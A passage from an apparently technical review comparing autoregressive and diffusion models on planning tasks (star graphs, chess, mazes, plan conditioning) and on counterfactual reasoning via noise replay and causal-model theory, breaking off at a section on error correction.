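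A related change, training a model to predict several future nodes at each point in a path, also helps when the model must learn a fixed map from example paths. If the examples include paths from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C, a next-token model may not combine them. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) cites accuracy above 90% on routes that need at most one such inference, but only about 60% when two are needed. The paper's multi-token models still generated paths one node at a time.

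Zhong and colleagues analyze a simplified one-layer transformer to explain why training a network to predict two steps ahead helps it plan. An extra matrix turns the prediction for the next node into a prediction for the one after, and learns roughly which nodes connect. Errors in the second prediction pass back through this matrix and train the main network to recognize which nodes can reach the goal. The network may also learn a few connections that don't exist, but the researchers still report better planning on synthetic graphs and on Blocksworld, a block-stacking task. The different training signal gives the network a richer map without changing how it generates.

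Frydenlund's first paper showed that an autoregressive transformer can in principle represent a solution to the star graph task, so the failure in training was not due to a lack of capacity. His second, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), presented several ways to get such models to learn a solution.

### How diffusion models solve the star graph

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compares how autoregressive and masked diffusion models learn to find paths through graphs. The two models had the same 12-layer transformer design and about 21.5 million parameters each. Both trained on up to 50 million newly generated random graphs. A model passed when it gave the whole path correctly on more than 95% of test graphs at ten checks in a row.

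The autoregressive models passed for most graph sizes. One reason is that they had more data, since earlier experiments had used at most 200,000 graphs and repeated them. The other is that Trainin and colleagues also trained the models to predict the list of edges. When trained only on the path, the autoregressive models failed to converge even with 50 million graphs. Trainin and colleagues do not establish why predicting the edges helps. One possibility is that most nodes appear in two edges, so predicting the list rewards a model for linking edges that share a node, which it must also do to find the arm.

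The diffusion models needed far fewer examples, and their advantage grew with the size of the graph. Trainin and colleagues also recorded which nodes the models filled in first. When filling one node per pass, the diffusion models consistently worked from the goal back to the centre, though nothing in training prescribed this order.

Three changes to the task confirmed that the diffusion model's advantage came from the order in which it wrote the path. In one version, both models wrote the path backwards, which gave the autoregressive model the easier order too. In another, both predicted only the first step, so the diffusion model could no longer write the later nodes first. In the last, the question included the first step, so neither model had to choose an arm. In all three versions, the two models needed similar numbers of examples. The original gap therefore came from the transitions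 each model had to learn. If diffusion had made the network better at look-ahead in general, it should also have helped when the models predicted only the first step.

The learning curves fit this account. The diffusion models went from failure to near-perfect accuracy in one jump. The autoregressive models improved at the same point, presumably because they had learned single lookups, then plateaued for a long time before a second jump. Larger models reached both jumps sooner, but the gap remained.

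### The better map belongs to the model that needs it

Trainin and colleagues also examined how the networks represent the graph description. They clustered the node vectors and measured how well the clusters matched each node's distance from the centre. The match was much stronger in the autoregressive transformer than in the diffusion model, where it stayed low at every layer. The diffusion model instead retained information about each node's identity until much deeper in the network, as it would need to for single lookups.

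By this measure at least, the autoregressive model has the richer internal map of the graph, because it must choose the right arm before it has written anything. The diffusion model needs less of a map because its partial output contains the end of the path. Here iteration replaced part of the internal model instead of enriching it, as a written record does in the shuffled-cups example.

A second autoregressive design supports this. Mamba, a recurrent network without attention, also has to generate the path forwards. It represented distance from the centre more strongly than the diffusion model did, and in many layers more strongly than the autoregressive transformer did. It still needed more training examples than the diffusion model, so its stronger representation did not make up for having to generate the path in a harder order.

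Making the diffusion network fill in several nodes at a time gives the most direct evidence of what it can do in one pass. The table shows the average accuracy per node on graphs with two arms and a 20-node path.

| Nodes filled per pass | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96% |
| 2 | 99.57% |
| 4 | 75.55% |
| 8 | 35.55% |

When the network filled in eight nodes per pass, accuracy in the middle of the path fell to about 4%. Each graph has only one right answer, so conflicting choices cannot be the cause. The network has learned to go back one or two nodes at a time, but it handles longer connections poorly. At these speeds it also begins to fill in nodes from the centre outwards, mostly wrongly. Trainin and colleagues interpret this as a weak, fragile ability to look further ahead.

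### Whether working backwards counts as planning

Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models found an efficient shortcut instead of learning to look ahead. This is true of the network, which mostly makes single lookups, but less clearly true of the whole system. When the model finally writes the first step, its choice depends on the rest of the path, which is already in the partial output. This satisfies the definition of planning, except that later states are represented in the text and not in the activations. People also plan this way, for example when they start from the time of a flight and work back to when they should leave home.

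Working backwards is also a shortcut in that it relies on the reverse path having no branches. Trainin and colleagues tried a graph with junctions near both ends and gave the diffusion model a node in the middle of the path. The model worked outwards from that node in both directions, so it had not just learned to write from right to left. But this graph still had a place from which every step was certain, and Trainin and colleagues say it is unclear whether diffusion keeps its advantage on graphs without one.

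The advantage also depends on the model being able to fill in any part of the answer at any time. When the researchers split a ten-node path into two blocks of five, the model wrote the first block forwards because it could not yet fill in the later nodes. It worked backwards only within the second block. DiffusionGemma also writes one block at a time, so the same restriction would apply to its longer answers.

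Their tests on full-size models are suggestive, but they can't separate the method of generation from other differences. They compared DiffusionGemma and Dream with Gemma 4, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 on three tasks:

- Countdown, where the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target
- sudoku
- Trip Planning, where it arranges flights and stays in several cities

The diffusion models did better on Countdown and sudoku, and DiffusionGemma was the strongest overall. On Trip Planning, DiffusionGemma did much worse than the others, largely because the scoring program could not read the format of its answers.

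These models differ in size, data and later training, as Trainin and colleagues acknowledge. Google DeepMind ran DiffusionGemma both ways in its own tests, and doing the same on these tasks would have removed most of those differences. Higher scores on Countdown also don't show that a large model works backwards from the target.

Training by diffusion is not always reliable, even on star graphs. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared masked diffusion with autoregression on star-graph path-finding, linear regression and sudoku. Standard masked diffusion beat autoregression on sudoku, but it could not reliably learn linear regression and its training on path-finding was unstable. A variant called Scatter, which splits the output into blocks and writes one token of every block at a time, kept diffusion's advantage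 on path-finding. Generating in any order helps only if the model learns a useful order in training, and the details of training can matter a lot, as Trainin and colleagues found with the loss on the edge list.

### Chess with a generated future

The star graph has a known end, whereas a chess player has to work out what the future might look like. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu et al., 2025) trains a model called DiffuSearch to generate that future along with its move. From the current board, the model fills in the next move, the resulting board, the opponent's reply, the board after that and so on, for four moves in total. It uses masked diffusion over 20 steps and can mask uncertain tokens again, so the first move can still change while the model fills in what follows. The training examples come from Stockfish, a strong conventional chess engine.

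The table compares DiffuSearch with other small transformers trained on the same games. The Elo ratings measure playing strength and come from a tournament among the models.

| Player | Elo, 10,000 games | Puzzles solved | Elo, 100,000 games | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass policy | 1075 | 4% | 1467 | 21% |
| Policy with tree search | 1186 | 7% | 1469 | 21% |
| Network that scores every legal move | 1294 | 13% | 1521 | 24% |
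| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 39% | 1995 | 58% |

DiffuSearch beat the tree search by a wide margin, but the tree search was weak because it relied on a second network to evaluate positions, and that network had too little training data to do this well. In the smaller setting, choosing moves by its evaluations alone matched the recommended move only 21% of the time. With 100,000 games, simulating 100 continuations per move added only two Elo points. Stockfish, which also searches, scored 2689. The result shows that a generated future can be more useful than a search with a bad evaluator, but it doesn't show that a generated future can replace a good search.

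The controls are more informative. They all use 10,000 games and measure how often the model chooses Stockfish's move.

| What the model learns to generate | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Next move only | One pass | 22.1% |
| Move and future | One pass for everything | 20.6% |
| Move and future | Autoregressive | 27.4% |
| Move and future | Masked diffusion | 41.3% |
| Move, random later moves, correct boards | Masked diffusion | 39.5% |
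| Move, random later moves, random boards | Masked diffusion | 22.7% |
| Move and later moves, no boards | Masked diffusion | 15.1% |

Predicting the whole future in one pass did not help. The autoregressive model improved a little, which Ye and colleagues attribute to training on more examples of moves. It writes its own move first, so the future it then generates cannot affect that choice. Only the diffusion model can use the future it generates to choose its move, and its accuracy is twice that of the one-pass version.

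The comparison changes the training as well as the number of passes, so it is weaker evidence for repetition than it looks. When Ye and colleagues gave a trained DiffuSearch more steps, its accuracy rose only modestly, and adding layers to the network helped more. Much of the advantage therefore probably comes from training on partly filled futures.

The results with random moves suggest that DiffuSearch gains mainly from learning how moves change the board, which would be a richer model of the game's dynamics. The model cannot learn which line is best from random later moves. But as long as the boards correctly showed the effects of those moves, accuracy was nearly as high as with Stockfish's moves. When the boards were random too, the benefit disappeared. Ye and colleagues call the process implicit search, but a search should depend much more on whether the moves it considers are good.

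The futures that DiffuSearch generates also become unreliable further ahead. Its first move is almost always legal and the first predicted board is accurate, but only half of its fourth moves are legal. That is still far above the 1.6% expected by chance, and the predictions improve with more data. Researchers could test whether the model uses these futures to choose a move by replacing a predicted board partway through generation and checking whether the move changes.

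### Several plans or one

When several plans would work, a model can either keep them all available or commit to one. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) studies this choice mainly in simulated robots, but also includes a maze experiment that compares diffusion with single-pass prediction. The experiment uses three models that share a maze encoder and an autoregressive network for choosing moves. One model first generates a plan, in the form of a coarse picture of the route, through 50 steps of diffusion. Another predicts that picture in one pass by regression, and the third has no plan.

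Each maze has at least two equally short routes. Over 16 samples, the diffusion model's plans covered both, while the regression model always gave the same plan. The researchers could also steer the diffusion model towards a chosen route. The model without a plan head can't be steered this way because it produces no plan. When one route was secretly forbidden, choosing among the diffusion model's plans based on past success raised performance to 100%. This method can't help the regression model because it produces only one plan.

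These results bear more on whether a model can access alternative routes than on the quality of its internal world model. The average of two route pictures shows both routes faintly, so the regression model may well represent both but have no way to select one. The evidence is also thin, because each model was trained only once per type of maze and the diffusion model had a higher learning rate than the other two.

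Another of their experiments shows that keeping alternatives available doesn't require iteration. A robot hand had to grasp an object that it could hold at either of two angles. One single-pass model predicted four candidate plans and a probability for each, and training corrected only the closest candidate, as with DeltaWorld. The researchers read its output in two ways, without changing the weights. Steering measures how much requesting one angle or the other changed the result.

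| Plan model | Invalid plans | Layouts with both angles found | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, regression | 100% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Single pass, most likely of four candidates | 3% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Same weights, candidate chosen at random | 7% | 90% | 0.48 |
| Flow model, a few steps | 14% | 100% | 0.31 |

When the single-pass model sampled a candidate from its predicted probabilities, it covered both angles nearly as well as the flow model and produced fewer invalid plans. It also had a higher steering score, though the two models received requests in different ways. The single-pass network had already represented both grasps, but its outputs didn't show this when it always returned the most likely one.

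Cercola and colleagues also ask when a plan affects what a robot does. They suggest that it matters only if it contains information that the robot cannot already get from what it sees. To measure this, they train a probe to predict the decision $y$ from the robot's observation $c$ and calculate

$$\tilde R = 1-\frac{H(y\mid c)}{\ln m},$$

where $m$ is the number of options and $H$ is the probe's average uncertainty. If there are two options and the probe can only guess, $H=\ln 2$ and $\tilde R=0$, so the plan supplies all the information about the decision. If the observation settles the matter, $\tilde R=1$ and the plan is redundant.

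In one set of robot tasks, $\tilde R$ was 0.47 because the demonstrations followed the robot's habits, and changing the plan had little effect on its behaviour (a steering score of 0.19). When the researchers used demonstrations that showed different choices in the same scene, $\tilde R$ fell to zero and the steering score rose to 0.65. A network can therefore contain a readable plan that it barely uses, because it has learned that the scene alone usually determines the action.

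### Plans from another model

If denoising steps do not produce a good plan, a diffusion model may gain more than an autoregressive one from being given a plan. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (St Sauver, 2026) tested this with the diffusion model LLaDA and the autoregressive model LLaMA 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem without seeing the correct answer, and both models received the same plans in their prompts.

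| Test | LLaDA alone | With plan | LLaMA alone | With plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.6% | 87.2% | 82.0% | 87.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.2% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 47.0% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 35.8% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 49.6% |
| Countdown | 19.1% | 31.2% | 19.1% | 31.2% |

On GSM8K, the plan added 11.6 points for LLaDA, a diffusion model, and 5.7 for LLaMA, an autoregressive one. St Sauver explains the difference as a coordination problem. A diffusion model works on the beginning and end of an answer at the same time, and a plan gives it a fixed reference that keeps all positions consistent. In an autoregressive model, the earlier tokens already provide much of that reference.

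But LLaDA also started lower, and both models ended at nearly the same score, as we would expect if the quality of the plans limited the scores. To check this, St Sauver weakened LLaMA by storing its weights at lower precision, which reduced its score without a plan to 73.2%. The plan then added 7.1 points, still fewer than for LLaDA, though the weakened model sometimes repeated itself, which may have reduced the gain. The difference in starting scores probably explains part of the difference in gains on GSM8K. LLaDA had no clear advantage on the harder mathematics problems or Countdown.

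Extra denoising did not make up for the lack of a plan. Doubling LLaDA's steps added 3.7 points on GSM8K and slightly lowered its score on MATH500. LLaDA also gained nothing when it wrote its own plan first (74.9%), and plans from LLaMA 3.1 made it slightly worse (74.0%). The benefit came from a stronger model's ideas about the problem, which LLaDA could follow but did not produce itself. Since LLaMA's plans didn't help either, this weakness in planning may have more to do with the size and training of these models than with diffusion.

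Further tests on GSM8K changed the content of the plan. A plan with the wrong strategy reduced LLaDA's score to 59.3%, so the model did follow the plan. Random tokens gave 78.2% and a real plan with its words shuffled gave 80.0%, so some of the benefit did not come from planning. A plan with the right strategy but the wrong numbers gave 74.5%, close to the score with no plan, while the intact plan gave 86.9% in the same experiment. The wrong numbers therefore removed the whole benefit, although St Sauver concludes from the closeness to the no-plan score that LLaDA is robust to wrong values.

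The plan in these tests comes from outside the network, so it reduces the work the network has to do, as the given end node does in the star graph. Because the star-graph question names the last node, a diffusion model can start there and use each node it fills in to find the next. In a word problem, the end is the unknown answer, so the model has no fixed point from which to work backwards.

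## Counterfactual reasoning

A counterfactual question is about how a past case would have gone if something had been different, such as whether a patient who recovered after taking a drug would have recovered without it. Planning, by contrast, requires predictions about actions not yet taken. Iterative generators seem well suited to counterfactual questions because we can change part of an output and let the model redo the rest. Whether the new output answers the question depends on what it keeps from the original case, and on assumptions that we can't check by generating more outputs.

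### Observation, action and hindsight

Suppose a hospital gives a drug mainly to its sickest patients. Those who take it may then recover less often than those who don't, which helps predict who will recover. But we can't infer from this how many patients would recover if the hospital gave everyone the drug, because that depends on what the drug does. Even if we knew that number, we still wouldn't know whether Anna, who took the drug and recovered, would have recovered without it.

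Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in calling these questions association, intervention and counterfactuality. If $X$ is the treatment and $Y$ the outcome, association concerns $P(Y\mid X=x)$, the chance of recovery among people who got treatment $x$. Intervention concerns $P(Y\mid do(X=x))$, the chance of recovery when someone sets the treatment to $x$ regardless of the patient's condition. A world model that predicts the result of a robot's action is meant to estimate the second quantity, but it may learn the first if the reasons for choosing the recorded actions also affected the results.

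Pearl's method for counterfactuals has three steps: abduction, action and prediction (Sanchez and Tsaftaris, 2022, *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*). Abduction infers the hidden circumstances of the case from what happened. Action changes the cause, and prediction recomputes the outcome under the same circumstances.

Suppose a delivery takes 30 minutes, plus 10 for each stop, plus a delay that depends on traffic. Yesterday's van made two stops and took 65 minutes, so traffic added 15. With the same traffic but no stops, yesterday's trip would have taken 45 minutes. A forecast for tomorrow's trip without stops would use the average delay instead, so if that is 5 minutes, the forecast would be 35.

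Some environments, such as Othello, have no hidden circumstances. The list of moves determines the board, so working out how the board would look after a different last move only requires applying the rules to that move. Predicting how the opponent would have replied is harder, because the reply depends on the opponent's thinking, which the board does not show.

### Two worlds with the same data

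Let $X$ and $U$ be fair coins that land on 0 or 1, and suppose nobody can see $U$. In world A, $Y=U$. In world B, $Y=X \text{ xor } U$, which is 1 when exactly one coin shows 1.

| $X$ | $U$ | $Y$ in world A | $Y$ in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An observer of either world sees each combination of $X$ and $Y$ a quarter of the time. Experiments don't distinguish the two worlds either, since $Y$ is a fair coin whichever value the experimenter gives to $X$.

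Suppose we observe $X=0$ and $Y=1$ and ask what $Y$ would have been if $X$ had been 1. In both worlds, abduction gives $U=1$. Setting $X$ to 1 and recomputing then gives $Y=1$ in world A and $Y=0$ in world B. If $X$ is a treatment and $Y$ is recovery, the treatment does nothing in world A. In world B, it cures everyone who would have stayed ill and harms everyone who would have recovered, and these effects cancel out on average.

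A generator trained on records from world A therefore has the same ideal predictions as one trained on records from world B. More data, more layers or more denoising steps can bring a network closer to those predictions, but they cannot enable it to distinguish world A from world B. Ravfogel and colleagues state the general result that two causal models can give the same predictions for every intervention and still give different predictions for counterfactuals.

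Further assumptions can determine the answer. If the treatment never harms anyone, world B is impossible. Treated and untreated people recover equally often, so if nobody is harmed, nobody benefits either, and the answer must be 1. A blood test that revealed $U$ would also determine the answer, because experimenters could then compare treated and untreated patients with the same result.

### Rewriting a text with the same luck

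A simple way to pose a "what if" question to a language model is to change a word in its output and let it continue from there. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) shows why this falls short of a counterfactual. In the paper's example, a model generates the answer that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue, the next words may be thanks for asking and the same question in return. But that could happen even if we kept "blue", because the model draws new random numbers for every continuation. We therefore can't tell which differences come from the changed word and which come from the new random numbers.

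Masked diffusion lets us fix any part of a text and regenerate the rest, but the result may reflect association rather than causation. If we fix the words "the pavement was wet" and let the model fill in the weather, it will probably write that it had rained. Wetting the pavement does not cause rain, so the model has used our edit as evidence about the weather. An autoregressive model leaves the text before the edit unchanged, but that helps only if the text mentions causes before their effects.

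To separate the effect of a change from luck, Chatzi and colleagues reuse the random numbers. They choose each token by the rule

$$w=\arg\max_v\,\big[\log p(v)+g_v\big],\qquad g_v=-\log(-\log r_v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ and $r_v$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each token in the vocabulary. The $g_v$ are called Gumbel noise, and the rule picks each token with exactly the probability $p(v)$. The sampler records the state of its random number generator at each position. After an edit, the model computes new probabilities and the sampler combines them with the old noise.

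Suppose the model gave token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the sampler picked A. If an edit raises A's probability to 0.7, reusing the original sampling noise is certain to pick A again. If the edit lowers it to 0.3, reusing the noise picks A with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, whereas a fresh draw would pick it only 30% of the time. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that reusing the noise always makes the original token more likely than it would be in a fresh draw.

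Chatzi and colleagues tried the method on a story by Llama 3 about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything. When they renamed her Maeve and generated the rest with fresh noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it matched for several lines, until Maeve reached the island, wished for her lost love and got him back. Because the noise was the same, the new name alone had changed the ending. Across 4,000 edited answers to ordinary questions, continuations that reused the original noise were consistently closer to the original text than those with fresh noise.

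The method can also reveal effects that don't show up in averages. Llama 3 generated census records for 114 fictional people, and the men and women had the same median income. When Chatzi and colleagues changed a person's sex and regenerated the record with the same random noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, while most women's stayed the same or rose.

Ravfogel and colleagues infer possible sampling noise for text when the original noise wasn't stored. At each position, they draw a score for the token that appears in the text, then draw scores for all the other tokens, rejecting any that are higher. Subtracting the model's log-probabilities from these scores gives noise that could have produced the text. They then edit the model and regenerate the text with the same noise. In one test, they altered a few of GPT-2 XL's weights to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, then regenerated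 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. About 55% of the new versions placed it in Rome, and 45% still placed it in Paris. Some unrelated details also changed. One sentence originally said that Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in 1308, but the new version said that Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108.

The 45% probably understates the edit's effect. Every original sentence contained "Paris", and replaying the noise favours the original token, so fresh samples from the edited model should contain "Paris" less often. The side effects are more informative. An intervention on hidden activations may have similar side effects, and replaying the noise would help separate them from chance.

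### Whose counterfactual it is

These methods carry out all three of Pearl's steps, but they describe the generator's own sampling process. A language model trained on records of the coins learns to give $Y=0$ and $Y=1$ equal probability for either value of $X$, whichever world the records come from. If it has written $X=0$ and $Y=1$ and we change $X$ to 1, the probabilities for $Y$ stay the same, so reusing the old noise gives $Y=1$ again, which is the answer for world A. A sampler that swapped the noise values producing 0 and 1 whenever $X=1$ would generate the same records equally often, but it would give the answer for world B.

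So noise replay shows what this model would have written with this sampler. Both groups say that the answer depends on the sampler. They prefer Gumbel noise partly because it makes small changes to the probabilities unlikely to alter the text, which is sensible for comparing texts. In medicine, the same choice would mean assuming that treatments rarely help some people while harming an equal number of others.

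Replaying a generation with one thing changed does not require iteration. A one-step image generator takes noise as an input, so we can keep the noise and change the description. Iteration helps when we start with an existing image and have to find the noise that would produce it, because a diffusion model that adds no randomness along the way can run in reverse, while a one-step generator usually can't.

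Sanchez and Tsaftaris use this reversal for abduction. Their model runs an image back to noise step by step, much as Esmati and colleagues did with videos. For the action step, they choose a new class $y'$ for the image, such as a different digit. For prediction, they denoise again from the recovered noise, and at each step they change the network's noise estimate $\epsilon_\theta$ to

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\eta\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y'\mid x_t).$$

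Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised image, $\alpha_t$ is the share of the original signal left at step $t$, and $p_\phi$ is a classifier trained on noisy images. The gradient points towards images that the classifier would put in the new class, and $\eta$ sets how strongly to follow it. Setting $\eta=0$ reproduces the original image, while $\eta=3$ produces an image that belongs to the new class but has little in common with the original. A value of $\eta=0.7$ worked best on handwritten digits.

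Nobody knows what a handwritten 4 would have looked like as a 9, so Sanchez and Tsaftaris score the results on realism and on how little they differ from the original. Their method beat two earlier ones on both measures. But a small change can still be the wrong one. Suppose brightness follows the same bell curve, centered on zero, in two classes of image. One model might set brightness to a noise term $\varepsilon$ in both classes, while another sets it to $\varepsilon$ in the first class and $-\varepsilon$ in the second. Both models would generate the same distribution of images, but changing the class of a bright image would leave it bright under the first model and make it dark under the second. The method also takes the causal structure as given, and the experiments involve only two variables, the class and the image.

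### Moving one patch of a video

"Counterfactual" has a looser meaning in work on video. Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, define it as a modified input. Their network receives all of one video frame and about 1% of the patches in a later one, and learns to fill in the rest, which requires inferring from a few patches how the objects have moved. It predicts in one pass by regression, so it is not an iterative generator.

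In a *motion counterfactual*, the researchers take a single photograph, copy a patch of an object such as a cup to a slightly different place in an otherwise blank second frame, and have the network complete that frame. Often the whole cup moves, which shows where its edges are, although no objects were labelled in training. There is no observed second frame from which to infer what really happened, so by Pearl's standard this is an intervention at most.

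Editing a patch does not always work as an intervention either. Bear and colleagues found that moving one patch could shift the entire scene, as if the camera had turned. In a real video, a displaced patch can be evidence that the camera turned, but pushing a cup does not turn it. As in the wet pavement example, the network had processed the edit as evidence. The researchers fixed this by training a version that also receives the camera's motion as input and setting that motion to zero.

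Their *appearance counterfactual* is closer to Pearl's. The researchers take two real frames, add a small coloured mark to the first, and keep a few patches of the second. The network completes the second frame with and without the mark in the first, and the difference between the two completions shows where the marked point went. The patches carry information about how things moved on that occasion, so they serve as the abduction step. The method assumes that a small mark would not have changed the motion, which is easy to accept.

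*World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (Kotar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaces the regression network with a 7-billion-parameter autoregressive transformer. A special token indicates which patch comes next, so the model can generate patches in any order, one at a time or all in a single pass. As in masked diffusion, generating them one at a time avoids mismatches between patches.

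The new model tracks points far better than the earlier network, with an average position accuracy of 65% against 26% on the DAVIS videos. But Kotar and colleagues measured this with single-pass predictions. They add the mark, compute the probabilities for every patch at once, and look for the patch whose probabilities change the most. The improvement therefore can't come from generating in steps. It probably comes partly from predicting a full distribution instead of an average, and partly from the larger network and its 1.4 trillion tokens of video.

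| Method | What it keeps from the original case | What the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Change a word, continue with fresh noise | The text before the change | An edit |
| Change a word, replay the noise (Chatzi and colleagues) | Earlier text and stored noise | A counterfactual about the generator |
| Change the model, replay inferred noise (Ravfogel and colleagues) | Noise that fits the text | A counterfactual about the generator |
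| Reverse the diffusion, change the class (Sanchez and Tsaftaris) | Recovered noise | A counterfactual if the assumed causal model is right |
| Move a patch of a photograph (Bear and colleagues) | The photograph | An edit, or an intervention if nothing else changes |
| Mark a point in a real video (Bear and colleagues; Kotar and colleagues) | Parts of the real second frame | Close to a true counterfactual |

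### What a robust agent must know

These methods all examine what we can get out of a trained generator. Separate theoretical work examines what a system must have learned if it behaves well enough. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that sees part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a score. The environment can then change in known ways. For example, someone might fix a variable at a certain value or shift it by a constant. The agent is told what has changed but gets no chance to practise.

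They prove that, for almost all such tasks, the best decisions under every change of this kind contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's causal structure and probabilities. The reconstruction covers every variable that affects the score, including ones the agent never sees. If the agent falls short of the best possible score by a small amount $\delta$, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missing. They also show that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions.

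A simple case shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose the agent bets on whether $Y$ will be 0 or 1 and scores a point if it is right. We set $X$ to 1 and want to know $p$, the probability that $Y$ is then 1. We tell the agent that, with probability $q$, something will force $Y$ to 0. The chance that $Y=1$ is now $(1-q)p$, so an ideal agent stops betting on 1 when

$$(1-q)\,p=\tfrac12 .$$

If we raise $q$ slowly and the agent switches at 0.375, then $p=0.8$. We can thus infer the effect of $X$ on $Y$ from the agent's bets alone. The full proof uses many such mixtures to find the rest of the model.

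The result holds "regardless of how the agent is trained or the details of its architecture", so it applies equally to networks that answer in one pass, denoise an answer or reason in text. If two of these networks handle the full range of changes equally well, both must have the causal information. The theorem does not establish which kind is more likely to acquire that information, and it does not apply to a network that lacks the depth to make good decisions.

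The proof also makes two demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in its environment, and its decision must affect only the score, not the environment, which excludes most robots and games. Richens and Everitt expect that the second restriction could be removed. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) argue that sufficiently general agents must have learned a predictive model of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to environments that behave randomly and are only partly visible to the agent.

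In the 2024 theorem, saying that an agent "contains" a causal model means that an observer could work out the model from the agent's decisions. A table listing the best decision for every possible change would satisfy the theorem, so it does not guarantee an internal world model in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

It also covers only interventions. If nobody can observe or set $U$, the best bets in world A and world B are the same under every change to $X$ and $Y$. An agent could therefore bet optimally in both worlds without knowing what would have happened to Anna.

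### Learning the three steps

Networks can learn to answer counterfactual questions when the form of the mechanism leaves only one answer. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) trained transformers and recurrent networks to infer the mechanism from examples in the prompt. In a linear case such as $y=3x+u$, where $u$ is noise, seeing $x=2$ and $y=7$ gives $u=1$, so $y$ would have been 16 if $x$ had been 5. The network has to estimate the function from the examples and carry the noise over from the observed case. Both kinds of network learned to do this, and also learned a version based on the rise and fall of predator and prey populations, but they needed varied training data.

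In these problems, each value of $y$ fits only one value of $u$, so abduction has a definite result. World B also has this property, but the linear problems are solvable because their examples come from a family of functions in which $u$ has the same meaning for every $x$.

The transformers relied on attention and on having enough layers, which fits a calculation that has to find the noise before using it. With a chain of thought, a model could write the noise down and recompute the outcome from it, and this should matter more as the recomputation gets longer.

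These results do not show whether writing out the steps helps in practice. Testing this would require one model to answer the same questions directly and with a chain of thought, at several lengths of recomputation. The model should also answer ordinary "what if" questions of the same length, since a gain on both would suggest that it needed more serial computation rather than having particular trouble with abduction. For diffusion language models, the equivalent test would vary the number of denoising steps with the weights fixed. The questions would have to specify the mechanism fully. Chatzi and colleagues note that existing tests of language models typically use multiple-choice questions based on human-written counterfactual statements, and a model can do well on those by sharing people's assumptions about how the world works.

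## Error correction

A system that builds an answer in steps can go wrong at any of them, and every later step works from the result. Suppose each step goes wrong independently with probability $e$ and no later step can repair the damage. The chance of getting through $n$ steps without a mistake is then

$$P=(1-e)^n.$$

If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of making no errors is 37% after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000. LeCun has used this argument against autoregressive language models. The arithmetic is correct, but real errors are not fully independent, and some can be corrected later.

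### How fast errors build up

Errors tend to cluster. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. The average rate is still 1%, but the model now completes 57% of its 100-step tasks, because most of the errors fall on tasks that would have failed anyway. At the same average rate, success is also more likely when one mistake leads to others, since only the first can spoil a run. The definition of a step also matters. A 100-word answer may contain only 20 choices that affect whether it is right, and a 1% error rate on those gives an 82% chance of success.

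Repair changes the result more. Let $p_t$ be the chance that the state is correct after step $t$, and suppose each step repairs a wrong state with probability $r$. Then

$$p_{t+1}=(1-e)\,p_t+r\,(1-p_t),$$

and in the long run $p_t$ settles at $r/(e+r)$. With $e=0.01$ and $r=0.2$ this is 95%, however many steps follow.

The first formula gives the chance that no error has ever occurred, and the second gives the chance that the state is correct at a particular moment. A model can fix a bad line in a proof later because only the final version matters, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass. Rollout validity allows no repair. If one error in ten is permanent, the chance of avoiding a permanent error falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, rather than after 100 as it would if every error were permanent. Repair then makes longer runs possible, but that chance still declines exponentially.

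*When to Intervene?* (2026) found that language-model agents carrying out tasks on a computer recovered without outside help from 659 of 1,202 errors (55%) on desktop tasks and 66 of 201 (33%) on web tasks. On the desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 44%, Kimi K2.5 from 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64%. If agents made errors on 1% of steps and failed after any error they did not recover from, a 55% recovery rate would let them complete 64% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% without recovery. But these agents can see what their actions did to the screen, and a model that only writes text gets no such feedback.

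*TIPS* (2026) tested repair without feedback in a diffusion language model. The researchers took correct answers, went back to a late stage of generation and replaced one to eight visible tokens with random ones. With eight passes left, the system restored the exact original token in 42 to 46% of cases. If every pass was equally likely to make the repair, $r$ was about 0.07, and an error rate of 1% per pass would leave 88% of tokens correct in the long run. That estimate is probably optimistic, because a random token usually looks out of place, while a model's own mistakes tend to look reasonable.

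### Coherent and false

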